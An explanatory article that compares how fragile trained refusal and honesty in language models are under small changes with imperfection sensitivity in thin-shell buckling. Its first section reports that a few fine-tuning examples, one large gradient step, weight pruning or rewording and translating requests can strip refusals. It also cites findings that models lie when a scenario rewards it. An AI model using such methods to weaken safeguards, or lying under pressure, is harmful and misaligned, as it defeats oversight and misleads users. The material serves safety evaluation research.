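# Imperfection Sensitivity of Trained Safety Behaviour under Small Perturbations

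## What does it mean for safety behaviour to be sensitive to small changes?

In structural engineering, imperfection sensitivity is how much strength a structure loses when its shape, material or loading departs slightly from the design. A similar question arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly, but a small later change, such as a brief round of extra training, sometimes weakens that behaviour far more than its size would suggest. A small change to a model's weights, training data or input is called a perturbation, whether it is accidental or chosen by an adversary. Judging how sensitive a model is requires measuring both how much of the behaviour it lost and how small the perturbation was, and neither is straightforward to measure.

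### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine the model's output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse any kind of request. Post-training then adapts the base model for use, mostly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset.

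Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples of good responses to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it, starts with people comparing pairs of responses. A second network, the reward model, is trained to predict their preferences. Training then adjusts the language model's weights to favour outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. Safety training applies these methods to harmful requests, with refusals as the examples to imitate or the responses to prefer. Most developers do this after pre-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) proposes starting earlier, with a larger body of safety text between pre-training and fine-tuning.

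A refusal learned this way is not a separate rule that the model looks up. It depends on the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, so later training on any subject can move it. (Companies often add filters around a model that block harmful inputs or outputs. Those belong to the product, and a change to the weights leaves them alone.)

Much of that later training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* as a less resource-intensive alternative to retraining every weight. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the trainable share to 0.01%. Training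 so few numbers can still change the model a lot, because the rank limits the structure of the update BA but not its magnitude.

### Measuring refusal and honesty

Researchers usually test refusal with a fixed list of harmful requests. One of the most reused lists is AdvBench, whose main part is 520 short instructions about malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), AdvBench's makers wrote the list by hand, without a formal taxonomy of harms, and found that safety-trained models refused nearly all of the plain requests. The share of requests that a model answers instead of refusing is its harmful-compliance rate. Papers often call this the attack success rate, even when no attack is used.

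A program usually counts the successful attacks, because there can be thousands of responses to read. The simplest programs look for stock phrases such as "I cannot help". Others are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, or general language models prompted to act as judges. The choice of evaluator can change the result. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight evaluators identical responses from two Llama models, produced by attaching adversarial text to the AdvBench requests. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. However, the attack success rate for Llama-3 was 1.9% with one classifier and 7.7% with another, compared with 5.0% when one of the researchers labelled the responses by hand. Llama-3 looked more robust than Llama-2 under the first classifier and less robust under the second. The gap arose partly because the second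 classifier wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and partly because the two classifiers used different standards for what counts as harm, which 23 of the 76 papers in the study's review did not define.

A perturbation can change the model's behaviour and also make measurements of that behaviour less accurate. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a phrase-matching detector missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals after eight characters of the prompt were changed. The miss rate was highest for the version of the model that seemed to refuse least, so some of the apparent loss of safety came from refusals the detector had missed.

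The choice of test set can determine whether a change appears to make a model safer or less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion weights, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Results also vary by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning run on a small Llama model, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other arbitrary choices. The model fulfilled 73% of 440 harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in safety.

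Counting refusals is also becoming a less natural way to measure safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can safely give. A model trained this way may answer part of a borderline question and leave out the dangerous detail, which a phrase-matcher would score as compliance.

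Honesty needs a different test, because a false statement is not always a lie. A model that consistently gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is inaccurate but not dishonest. If it answers Canberra to a neutral question and Sydney when the prompt gives it a reason to mislead someone, it is lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned this distinction into a procedure in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief, without settling whether a model believes things as a person does. Then they put the same fact into a scenario that rewards a falsehood. They measure accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statement in the scenario with its belief. Among the models they studied, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of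 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). So if a perturbed model does worse on a trivia quiz, it may have started to lie or lost knowledge, and we can't tell which from the quiz score alone.

### Three kinds of change and their sizes

A perturbation can come from training, from a direct change to the weights, or from the prompt. Each kind is measured in its own units, and there is no simple conversion between them.

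For training, researchers usually count examples. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use ten harmful ones as a stress test, enough to undo most refusals in the models they tried. Another unit is the gradient step. The gradient is the direction in weight space along which the training error rises fastest, and one step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

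Here θ is all the weights, L is the training error on a batch of examples, and α is the step size. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) build their definitions on this formula in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. A model passes a static evaluation if, before any update, it gives none of the responses on a forbidden list. It passes a post-update evaluation, in their strict sense, if it still gives none of them after one step on a chosen dataset, whatever the step size.

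The number of training steps doesn't measure how small a change is unless α is also known. In the same experiments, a single step on 32 harmless examples barely affected an ordinary Mistral model with 7 billion weights when α was 0.0001, but the model broke down altogether when α was 0.001. The number of examples is also an incomplete measure, because a run can pass over ten examples once or a hundred times.

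Direct changes to the weights have a more obvious measure, the distance between the old weights and the new. Raw distance is misleading when some layers have much larger weights than others, so Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, scale the change to each layer. A perturbation of 0.1 in their units moves every layer by 10% of its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Another measure is the number of weights altered, but two edits of equal size by this count can have very different effects. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing a selected 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing similar shares elsewhere left its abilities intact.

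The simplest way to measure a change to a prompt is to count the characters or tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads) that changed. The two counts can differ, because the same string can be split into tokens in different ways, which can change many tokens without changing any characters. Translating a request into Chinese replaces every character but preserves the meaning. Anyone who calls a prompt change small therefore has to say whether they mean a small change in the text or in its meaning.

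### The typical change, the worst change and the point of failure

Even with the unit fixed, sensitivity can mean three different quantities, and much confusion comes from measuring one and reporting it as another. Let h(δ) be a model's harmful-compliance rate after a perturbation δ. The typical effect at size ε is the average of h(δ) over randomly chosen perturbations of that size. The worst-case effect is the highest value of h(δ) over all perturbations no larger than ε. The failure threshold is the size of the smallest perturbation for which h(δ) reaches a rate chosen to count as failure.

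The figures below are invented. Each of the three models complies with 1% of harmful requests when unchanged, and counts as having failed when that rate reaches 20%. The size of a change is the distance it moves the model in weight space, as a percentage of the norm of the weights.

| Model | Average rate after random changes of size 1% | Rate after the worst change up to size 1% | Smallest change that causes failure |
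|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| B | 2% | 90% | 0.4% |
| C | 8% | 12% | 3% |

A tester who tries only random changes will rank C as the weakest of the three models and see no difference between A and B. Searching for the worst change up to 1% reveals B's weakness and ranks A above C. But A fails abruptly just beyond that limit, while C tolerates a change nearly three times as large before it fails. The best model therefore depends on whether one expects random disturbance, an adversary held to a known limit, or changes with no guaranteed limit on their size.

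In spaces with many dimensions, one should expect the average perturbation to look harmless even when the worst case is bad. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined the smallest perturbation that changes the decision of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, and compared it with the random noise needed to do the same. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then proved how much the two differ in size. If an input lies at distance r from a flat boundary between two classes, a perturbation aimed straight at the boundary needs length r to reach it. A random direction in d dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of its length counts towards reaching it, so random noise must be roughly √d times longer. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the factor is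 about 388.

An adversary doesn't need control over every dimension. If the search can use only a random 1% of them, the smallest harmful perturbation grows just tenfold. The proof covers changes to one input at a time in classifiers whose boundaries curve little, so the factor of √d cannot simply be carried over to the billions of weights in a language model. But random trials on those weights may still reveal very little about the worst direction.

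The same gap appears in real data on prompts. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests in the original wording and in four rewordings that kept the meaning, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests and to a smaller share under each rewording, so on average rewording made it slightly safer. But different requests failed under different wordings, and 27.8% of the requests drew an unsafe answer under at least one of the five. Across all the models, between 5% and 13% of requests were safe in the original wording but unsafe in at least one other. To check that this was not chance, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models (not including Gemini), and none of the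 370 requests went from safe to unsafe. A "worst case" result should therefore specify whether it uses the worst single rewording for the whole test set or the worst rewording for each request, which is a stricter test.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also studies single requests. It estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a query as written and compares it with the probability for the most harmful of 25 rewrites.

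The threshold matters most when behaviour fails suddenly. Peng and colleagues moved the weights of four open models in random directions and found that refusal held steady within a certain distance, then collapsed in nearly a single step. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) defines directional sensitivity as the change in a safety score per unit of movement along a chosen direction. This slope is useful for comparing directions, but it can miss a sudden collapse. While behaviour holds steady, a slope measured over a short distance is close to zero, however near the collapse is.

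Ordinary fine-tuning fits neither the typical case, which describes random accidents, nor the worst case, which describes deliberate attacks. Its direction comes from the gradient of a training task, so it is not random, even though nobody chose it to weaken the model's refusals. Its effect may lie anywhere between the average and the worst, and can only be found by measurement. The worst case is also hard to establish, because a search may miss the most damaging change, in which case the true threshold may be lower than the measured one.

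Structural engineers face a comparable problem with thin shells, such as the wall of a rocket's fuel tank, which can buckle far below their calculated strength because of tiny flaws. They search for the most damaging flaw within a stated size limit, and they multiply the calculated strength by a knockdown factor, a number below one, to allow for flaws they cannot rule out. For a language model, refusal or honesty corresponds to the shell's strength, and a perturbation corresponds to the flaw. This is an analogy, not an established method for testing models, and some of its parts have no obvious counterpart. For example, an engineer can state the load on a shell in newtons, but it is much less clear what the load on a refusal would be.

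## Why do thin shells fail far below their calculated strength?

Buckling is a sudden change of shape under compression. A plastic ruler pressed end to end stays straight up to a certain load and then bows sideways. The plastic doesn't break, and it springs back when the load is removed, but the straight shape is unstable above that load. Engineers can calculate this load, called the classical buckling load, for an ideal structure with an exact shape and perfectly even loading. How close a real structure gets to it depends on what happens just after the structure buckles.

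### Stable and unstable buckling

A column that has begun to bow still carries the classical load, and slightly more as it bows further. A flat plate with supported edges can wrinkle deeply and go on taking more load. Both structures are stable after buckling, so a little more load produces a little more deflection. Flaws do limited harm to such structures. A slightly crooked column bends from the start, and faster as it nears the classical load, but that load remains a fair estimate of what it can bear. Hutchinson and Koiter, in *Postbuckling Theory*, note that engineers came to rely on the classical load when they had compared it only with experiments on columns or plates.

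A thin cylinder squeezed along its axis, or a hollow sphere under outside pressure, can support less load once it starts to buckle. If the load is a constant weight, the shell collapses suddenly. On a graph of load against deflection, the curve for a perfect shell climbs to the classical load and then falls steeply. A flawed shell deflects from the start, so its curve bends away early and falls after peaking at a lower load, which is the real shell's strength.

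Thin shells fail far below their calculated strength because their walls are hard to stretch or compress but easy to bend. While a shell keeps its shape, it carries load by compression within the wall, which makes it very stiff. If part of the wall flips inwards, the shell can give way mostly by bending. Hoff (1966), in *The Perplexing Behavior of Thin Circular Cylindrical Shells in Axial Compression*, credits Yoshimura with finding a pattern that a cylinder's wall can suddenly take on without stretching. Cylinders and spheres also have many buckling patterns with the same classical buckling load, so flaws of many shapes can set off a collapse.

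### From the classical formula to Koiter's thesis

Rudolf Lorenz, a civil engineer in Dortmund, derived essentially the classical formula for cylinders in 1908, and Stephen Timoshenko published the correct version in 1910:

σ = E/√(3(1 − ν²)) × t/R ≈ 0.6 E t/R

Here σ is the compressive stress at buckling, E is the stiffness of the material, t is the wall thickness and R is the radius. Poisson's ratio, ν, measures how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed, and is about 0.3 for most metals. An aluminium cylinder with a radius 1,000 times its wall thickness should buckle at about 42 megapascals, a stress that aircraft alloys easily withstand.

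In 1932 Wilhelm Flügge could find no published tests of cylinders under axial compression to check the theory against, so he tested cylinders he made from rubber and celluloid. According to Hoff, the celluloid ones buckled at 52% to 65% of the classical stress. Flügge attributed this to bending in the wall. The end supports stop the cylinder from widening as it shortens, which bends the wall near the ends, and small flaws in shape bend it elsewhere. This bending grows as the load approaches the classical value and can overstress the material before the load reaches it. Aircraft builders were by then using much thinner aluminium walls. Lundquist (1933) and Donnell (1934) tested cylinders with radii of up to 1,500 wall thicknesses, which often failed at stresses as low as 15% of the classical value. Flügge's explanation could not account for so large a gap.

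In papers on spheres (1939) and cylinders (1941), Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien showed that a shell with large buckles can be in equilibrium at a load far below the classical one. *Quantified 'shock sensitivity' above the Maxwell load* (2013) recounts that they suggested using the lowest such load as a practical lower bound on strength. The idea did not last, as calculations for the cylinder grew more accurate and Hoff and two colleagues eventually argued that an exact one would give a minimum close to zero for very thin walls. The lowest load that a buckled shell can hold is also a different quantity from the load at which a flawed shell starts to buckle.

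Warner Koiter worked out how to calculate the second quantity in wartime Holland and published the method in his 1945 doctoral thesis. The thesis was in Dutch and attracted little attention until the early 1960s. NASA issued an English translation in 1967. Donnell and Wan (1950) had already calculated how cylinders with initial flaws shorten under load, and NASA's design guideline *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) still includes a redrawn version of their curves.

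### Koiter's law

Koiter's theory takes its simplest form for a structure that has a single buckling pattern and behaves the same whether it deflects inwards or outwards. Budiansky and Hutchinson (1966), in *A Survey of Some Buckling Problems*, write the load on the perfect structure, just after buckling, as 1 + bx² times the classical load, where x is the deflection divided by the wall thickness. The coefficient b measures how fast the load rises or falls. If b is −1, a perfect structure that has deflected by half its wall thickness can hold only 75% of the classical load. When b is negative, the strength of a flawed structure follows

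(1 − s)^(3/2) = (3√3/2) √(−b) d s

where s is the load at which the flawed structure buckles, divided by the classical load, and d is the size of the flaw, divided by the wall thickness. Only the part of the flaw that matches the shape of the buckling pattern counts towards d.

The law takes two steps to derive. Let λ be the current load divided by the classical load. Near the buckling point, a flawed structure is in equilibrium when

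(1 − λ)x + bx³ = λd

As x grows from zero, λ rises to a maximum and then falls. At the maximum, 1 − λ + 3bx² = 0. Solving this for x and substituting the result into the first equation gives Koiter's law, where s is the maximum value of λ.

Budiansky and Hutchinson judge that b = −1 is about as severe as the compressed cylinder. With that value, a flaw of one hundredth of the wall thickness (d = 0.01) gives s ≈ 0.92, and a flaw of one tenth gives s ≈ 0.68. In a wall one millimetre thick, a flaw of a tenth of a millimetre removes about a third of the strength. The wall gives little visible warning, because it has deflected by only about a third of its thickness when it collapses.

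The cylinder needs a separate formula because many of its buckling patterns occur at the same load. For flaws shaped like regular rings around the cylinder, which Koiter found to be the most damaging of the classical buckling shapes, the formula is (1 − s)² = (3c/2) d s, with c = √(3(1 − ν²)). The table gives s from both formulas, with ν = 0.3.

| Flaw size ÷ wall thickness | Koiter's law, b = −0.1 | Koiter's law, b = −1 | Cylinder with ring-shaped flaws |
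|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In every column, even a small flaw causes a disproportionately large loss of strength. Under Koiter's law, the loss for small d grows as d to the power 2/3, so the curve of strength against flaw size is steepest at zero, where its slope is infinite. More precise manufacturing therefore reduces the loss by a smaller factor than it reduces the flaw. With b = −1, reducing the flaw from 0.1 to 0.01 of the wall thickness cuts the loss from 32% to 8%, whereas a loss proportional to the flaw would fall to 3.2%. Reaching 3.2% would take a flaw about 45 times smaller than the original.

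Engineers often strengthen a cylinder with ribs along its length. Ribs on the outside can give twice the classical buckling load of ribs on the inside, but Hutchinson and Koiter report that they may also make the cylinder much more sensitive to flaws, so part of the calculated gain may not appear in practice.

### Evidence that flaws are the main cause

Besides flaws in shape, the way a shell is supported can greatly reduce its buckling load. Hoff calculated that a long cylinder with one end completely free to deform would buckle at half the classical stress, or at 38% of it if the buckles need not be symmetrical about the axis. Letting the edge slip around the circumference roughly halves the load even when the end is otherwise held in place. These reductions are still too small to explain failures at 15% of the classical stress.

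The better evidence that flaws weaken shells comes from removing them. Hutchinson and Koiter cite two groups that made nearly perfect cylinders and found that they buckled very close to the classical load. *The geometric role of precisely engineered imperfections on the critical buckling load* (Lee, López Jiménez and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier experiments by Carlson on complete spherical metal shells, in which improving the surface and the loading raised the buckling pressure from 5% to 86% of the classical value. Tennyson and Muggeridge instead added known flaws by machining wavy profiles into five cylinders, and their tests gave some support to the calculated losses of strength.

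Koiter's law is exact only in the limit of very small flaws, and Hutchinson and Koiter warn that it's hard to know in general how far it can be trusted. For a complete sphere, the standard calculation holds only over a tiny range, which shrinks to nothing as the wall gets thinner. A more elaborate analysis was needed to show that the sphere is about as sensitive as the cylinder.

### What happens with larger flaws

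Under Koiter's law, s keeps falling towards zero as d increases, but the strength of real spheres levels off, at least when the imperfection is a dimple. Hutchinson and Thompson (2018), in *Imperfections and energy barriers in shell buckling*, calculated the buckling pressure of spheres with a smooth dimple at each pole. The pressure fell steeply at first, then levelled off at roughly 20% of the classical value once the dimple was deeper than about one wall thickness. This is about the depth at which the dimple cancels the sphere's curvature and leaves the wall nearly flat at the dimple's centre, which is 1.2 wall thicknesses for the dimple width they used.

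Lee and colleagues had already tested this on real shells, using dimples whose size they chose. Most earlier experimenters had to accept whatever flaws their manufacturing produced, so they had difficulty relating a particular flaw to a particular loss of strength. Lee and colleagues coated the inside of a flexible mould with liquid silicone, drained off the excess, and pressed a flat plate against the mould's pole while the remaining layer set. This produced a hemisphere about 25 millimetres in radius and 0.23 millimetres thick, with a dimple of known depth. They made 60 shells, with dimples up to about 2.4 wall thicknesses deep, and used moulds of three thicknesses to vary the dimple's width. Then they slowly drew air out of each shell until it buckled, and repeated the test three times per shell.

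The measured pressures agreed closely with a computer simulation and a simpler shell theory, and levelled off for deep dimples as predicted. This is strong evidence that a sphere's strength can be calculated accurately when its dominant flaw is known. The calculation is less useful for an ordinary manufactured shell, whose flaws nobody has measured.

Hutchinson and Thompson report that the shells without a deliberate dimple still buckled at about 70% to 80% of the classical pressure. Some of that shortfall may come from the clamped edge of the hemisphere. Ubamanyu, Reis and colleagues (2024) simulated both complete spheres and clamped hemispheres in *A numerical study on the buckling of near-perfect spherical shells*. The complete spheres approached the classical pressure as the dimple shrank to nothing, but the clamped hemispheres stayed near 80% because they buckled at the edge.

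The 20% floor should not be applied to other structures, because Hutchinson and Thompson stress that the compressed cylinder and the pressurised sphere are the most sensitive combinations of shell and load. Even between these two, the effect of a dent differs. In *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, Yang and Schneider (2026) simulated pushing together the ends of a cylinder with a single smooth dent until it buckled. For a narrow dent, the shortening needed to cause buckling levelled off at about 54% of the ideal value when the dent was around one wall thickness deep, and rose slightly for deeper dents.

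A larger dent can be safer than a smaller one. At one level of shortening, Yang and Schneider found that cylinders with dents about one wall thickness deep had buckled, while those with shallower or deeper dents remained stable. Width had a similar effect. With the depth fixed at one wall thickness and the shortening at half the ideal value, only dents within a narrow range of widths caused buckling. The cylinder can buckle in several ways, and a small change in the dent can change which happens first, sometimes causing an abrupt change in strength. They found no obvious single measure of dent size that ranked dents by how much they weakened the cylinder. Testing only the largest flaw allowed by a size limit could therefore miss the most damaging one.

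## How do engineers set a safe load for such a structure?

Engineers have to choose a safe load for a new shell before anyone has built it or measured its flaws. In the oldest method, they assume that the new shell could be as weak as earlier shells were in tests. They can also calculate which flaw of a given size would weaken the shell most, or push sideways on a loaded shell to see how easily it collapses. The oldest method is still the usual one in early design, but it can make modern shells heavier than necessary. NASA therefore now also allows engineers to calculate a shell's strength from the flaws that its manufacturing process tends to leave.

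### A lower bound from old tests

Early experimenters saw some cylinders fail at as little as 10% of the classical load, and even nominally identical cylinders gave very different results. Without an adequate theory, engineers multiplied the classical load by a factor taken from tests. In 1965 NASA set out this practice in a design guideline, SP-8007, which it revised in 1968 and 2020. The factor for plain cylinders in compression rests on about 200 tests from 1928 to 1960. The experimenters used metal and plastic cylinders, with radii from about 80 to 4,150 wall thicknesses. The recommended curve runs along the bottom of their results, not through the middle:

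γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), where φ = (1/16)√(R/t)

Here γ is the knockdown factor, R is the radius and t is the wall thickness. For a cylinder with a radius of 400 wall thicknesses, √(R/t) is 20, φ is 1.25 and γ is 0.36. An aluminium cylinder with these proportions has a classical buckling stress of about 106 megapascals, which the knockdown factor reduces to about 38. The factor is 0.58 at R/t = 100 and 0.22 at R/t = 1,000. NASA gives the formula only for ratios below 1,500.

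An engineer cannot tell from the curve how likely a new shell is to fall below it. NASA describes the curve as a good lower bound for most of the data, which implies that some results were lower. The old test cylinders were also not a random sample of the shells built today. There is less evidence for other designs. The 1968 edition suggested a factor of 0.75 for cylinders with closely spaced ribs, but most designers prefer 0.65, which matches the lowest result in a separate review of tests. The advice for unribbed cylinders made of layered, directional materials is based on tests of only 12 cylinders.

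The knockdown factor is easy to confuse with the factor of safety. A knockdown factor lowers the calculated strength, because a real shell has flaws. A factor of safety raises the load that the shell must withstand, above the largest load that engineers expect in service. The design is acceptable if

factor of safety × largest expected load ≤ knockdown factor × classical buckling load

A factor of safety of 1.4, chosen here for illustration, would limit the largest expected stress in the aluminium cylinder to 38/1.4, or 27 megapascals, about a quarter of the classical value. NASA does not apply the factor of safety to loads that help the shell resist buckling, such as internal pressure, because multiplying them by 1.4 would make the design look stronger than it is.

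In 1970 Almroth and two colleagues proposed a way to extend the old results to designs that few people had tested. They took the knockdown factor for a comparable plain cylinder and used Koiter's formula for ring-shaped flaws to calculate the size of flaw that would explain it. At R/t = 400 this is 0.47 wall thicknesses. They then assumed that the new design, with its ribs or composite layers, had a flaw of the same size, and calculated how much the flaw would weaken it. The designers of the Space Shuttle's external fuel tank used this method alongside the ordinary knockdown factor. But nobody measured the flaw, and its calculated size also includes the effect of any other weakness in the old tests, such as uneven loading.

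### Searching for the worst flaw

Instead of relying on past failures, an engineer can ask how weak a shell would be with the worst flaw that could get past inspection. This is an optimisation problem:

minimise P(w) over all flaws w with ‖w‖ ≤ ε

Here w is the flaw's shape (how far the wall departs from its ideal position at each point), P(w) is the load at which the flawed shell buckles, ‖w‖ measures the flaw's size, and ε is the limit on that size. The worst-case effect on a language model has the same form, with the highest harmful-compliance rate in place of the lowest load. The worst case depends on how one measures size, because a limit on the greatest depth allows different flaws from a limit on the average depth.

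*On Stability and the Worst Imperfection Shape in Solids with Nearly Simultaneous Eigenmodes* (Triantafyllidis and Peek, 1992) confirms an earlier result of Ho and Koiter for structures in which several buckling modes have the same classical load. The worst small flaw has the shape of the buckling path along which the load falls most steeply, and this path may combine several modes. The first buckling mode, the pattern in which a perfect structure starts to buckle, may therefore not be the worst flaw, because it doesn't show how fast the load falls once buckling has begun.

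A made-up structure with two modes shows how much this can matter. Suppose it buckles in a mixture of the two, in proportions a₁ and a₂, with a₁² + a₂² = 1. After buckling, the perfect structure can hold 1 + Qx² times the classical load, where x is the size of the deflection and

Q = 0.2(a₁⁴ + a₂⁴) − 2.4a₁²a₂²

Q is 0.2 in either mode alone, so the load rises after buckling and the structure seems safe. In an equal mixture of the two modes, Q is −0.5 and the load falls. If the structure has a flaw of size 0.1, in the same units as x, and the flaw is an equal mixture, it buckles at about 74% of the classical load. If a flaw of the same size has the shape of only one mode, the structure becomes unstable at about 82%, because deflection in that mode eventually causes deflection in the other. An engineer who analysed the modes one at a time would predict no collapse in either case.

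Peek and Triantafyllidis (1992), in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, carried out this search on 12 trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. Saving material can make a truss more sensitive to flaws. If an engineer slims the compressed bars until they would all buckle at the same load, the truss has a buckling mode for each of those bars, and the modes can interact. Peek and Triantafyllidis cite a lattice dome in Bucharest that failed at an estimated 40% of its theoretical buckling load.

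For these trusses, finding the most damaging flaw means minimising a quadratic function of each bar's share in the buckling, where the shares cannot be negative and must add up to one. The function may have many local minima, where no slight change to the flaw makes it more damaging but a very different flaw might be worse. Peek and Triantafyllidis tried two methods. The first enumerated combinations of up to five buckling bars, with a limit of 500,000 combinations. The second started an optimisation program from several different guesses and handled up to 100 modes. The two methods agreed wherever both were practical, and the worst pattern usually involved only a few bars. In some cases the enumeration found no valid solution, so only the optimiser gave an answer. Peek and Triantafyllidis thought they had found the true minimum in every case, but did not claim to be completely certain.

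Both papers use a theory that is exact only for very small flaws. Deml and Wunderlich (1997), in *Direct evaluation of the 'worst' imperfection shape in shell buckling*, avoided this restriction with a finite-element model, which divides the shell into many small pieces. They treated both the flaw and the deflection as unknowns at the points where the pieces join. A computer then solved one large set of equations for the deflection, the worst flaw and the lowest buckling load.

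Other searches cover fewer shapes. *Numerical investigation of the buckling behavior of axially compressed circular cylinders* (Wullschleger, 2006) fixed the depth of a dimple and searched over its height and width. For shells with no data on likely flaws, NASA recommends a search based on buckling modes. The engineer calculates every mode of the whole shell whose buckling load is within 20% of the lowest, then simulates flaws shaped like these modes and combinations of them, with root-mean-square depths of up to half the wall thickness.

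A restricted search can miss a worse flaw outside the range it covers. *A Unified Approach to Nonlinear Buckling Optimization of Composite Structures* (Lindgaard and Lund, 2011) describes a similar mistake that went unnoticed for decades in a standard test problem for buckling software. The accepted solution allowed the problem's curved panel to deform only symmetrically, but the panel buckles asymmetrically at a lower load.

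A wider search has the opposite problem, because the worst flaw may be one that no factory produces. NASA gives measurements of a rocket-tank cylinder, 4.2 metres in radius, welded together from eight curved panels. The wall bent inwards by about 23 millimetres at the welds, ten times the thickness of the skin between them, so the main component of the flaw repeated eight times around the circumference. Smaller components repeated 16, 24 or more times, and the cylinder was also slightly oval. The ring-shaped flaws that do so much damage in Koiter's theory consist instead of short ripples along the length. In cylinders like this one, those ripples are usually slight unless the design includes something that causes them, such as joints running around the circumference.

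Wagner, Hühne and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulating the Realistic Worst Case Buckling Scenario of Axially Compressed Unstiffened Cylindrical Composite Shells*, call the worst flaw a mathematical concept that should in theory give a lower bound on strength. If the search for that flaw finds the true minimum, the bound holds for every flaw within the size limit. Designing to this bound may make the wall thicker than any likely flaw would require.

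### Probing a loaded shell

A shell that can hold its load may still collapse if something knocks it. The energy barrier is the least energy a disturbance must supply to make the shell collapse at a given load. It shrinks to zero as the load approaches the buckling load.

Thompson, Hutchinson and Sieber (2017), in *Probing Shells Against Buckling*, explain how to measure it. An experimenter holds the load on the shell constant and slowly pushes a rigid probe into its side, recording the force F at each depth D. In the simplest case the force rises to a peak and then falls back to zero at some depth D*. At that depth the shell could balance without the probe, but only as a ball balances on top of a hill. With slightly less deflection it would spring back, and with slightly more it would collapse. The work done in getting there is the energy barrier:

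W = ∫ F dD, from D = 0 to D = D*

This is the area under the curve of force against depth. Repeating the test at other loads shows how the barrier shrinks as the load rises.

Thompson and colleagues report two sets of experiments. Marthelot and colleagues probed flexible hemispheres under air pressure. One hemisphere, with a radius 119 times its wall thickness, buckled at 74% of the classical pressure when it wasn't probed. They probed it at 11 lower pressures, and the energy barriers they measured agreed well with theory. Virot and colleagues probed drink cans while squeezing them from end to end. The force typically returned to zero only after the probe had moved a distance of several wall thicknesses, and the size of the probe's tip made little difference.

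In theory, the barrier for a perfect shell is very low when the load is within about 30% of the buckling load, and much higher when the load is below about half the buckling load. This gives engineers a reason to stay well below the buckling load even if they know it precisely. The barrier is only one measure of how well a loaded shell resists disturbance. A designer might care more about the greatest sideways force the shell can withstand, or how far its wall can move before the shell collapses.

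If the probe is far from the shell's worst flaw, the shell responds much as a perfect one would, and the experimenter overestimates the barrier. Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend probing enough places to be sure of finding the weakest. The force may also not follow a simple curve. At some depths the shell can jump suddenly to a different shape or start to buckle in a new direction, which could damage it even though the test is meant to be harmless. Extra probes can sometimes prevent this, but they complicate the experiment.

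Engineers also use a sideways push as a substitute for a flaw. They push a dimple into the shell, then increase the main load until the shell buckles. The single perturbation load approach bases the design load on this buckling load. The method is simple and repeatable, but it can set the design load too high for some shells, because another flaw may weaken the shell more than one dimple does.

### Are the old factors too cautious?

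NASA now says that the factors in SP-8007 can be too conservative for modern shells. Many of the test cylinders date from before engineers understood how much small flaws matter, and the experimenters did not tightly control how the cylinders were made or loaded. In high-precision tests, shells often reach 70% to 90% of the classical load. For the cylinder with R/t = 400, even 70% would be about twice the load that the formula allows. Designing to the formula can therefore make a rocket heavier than it needs to be.

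Designers need to know how weak a shell might be, and factory-made shells may have larger flaws than carefully made test cylinders. Good results from those cylinders therefore do not justify a higher factor for all shells. NASA instead calculates separate factors for particular designs and manufacturing processes. The method relies on each process leaving a characteristic pattern of flaws, which engineers call its imperfection signature. In the cylinder made from eight panels, for example, the signature was the inward bend at each weld.

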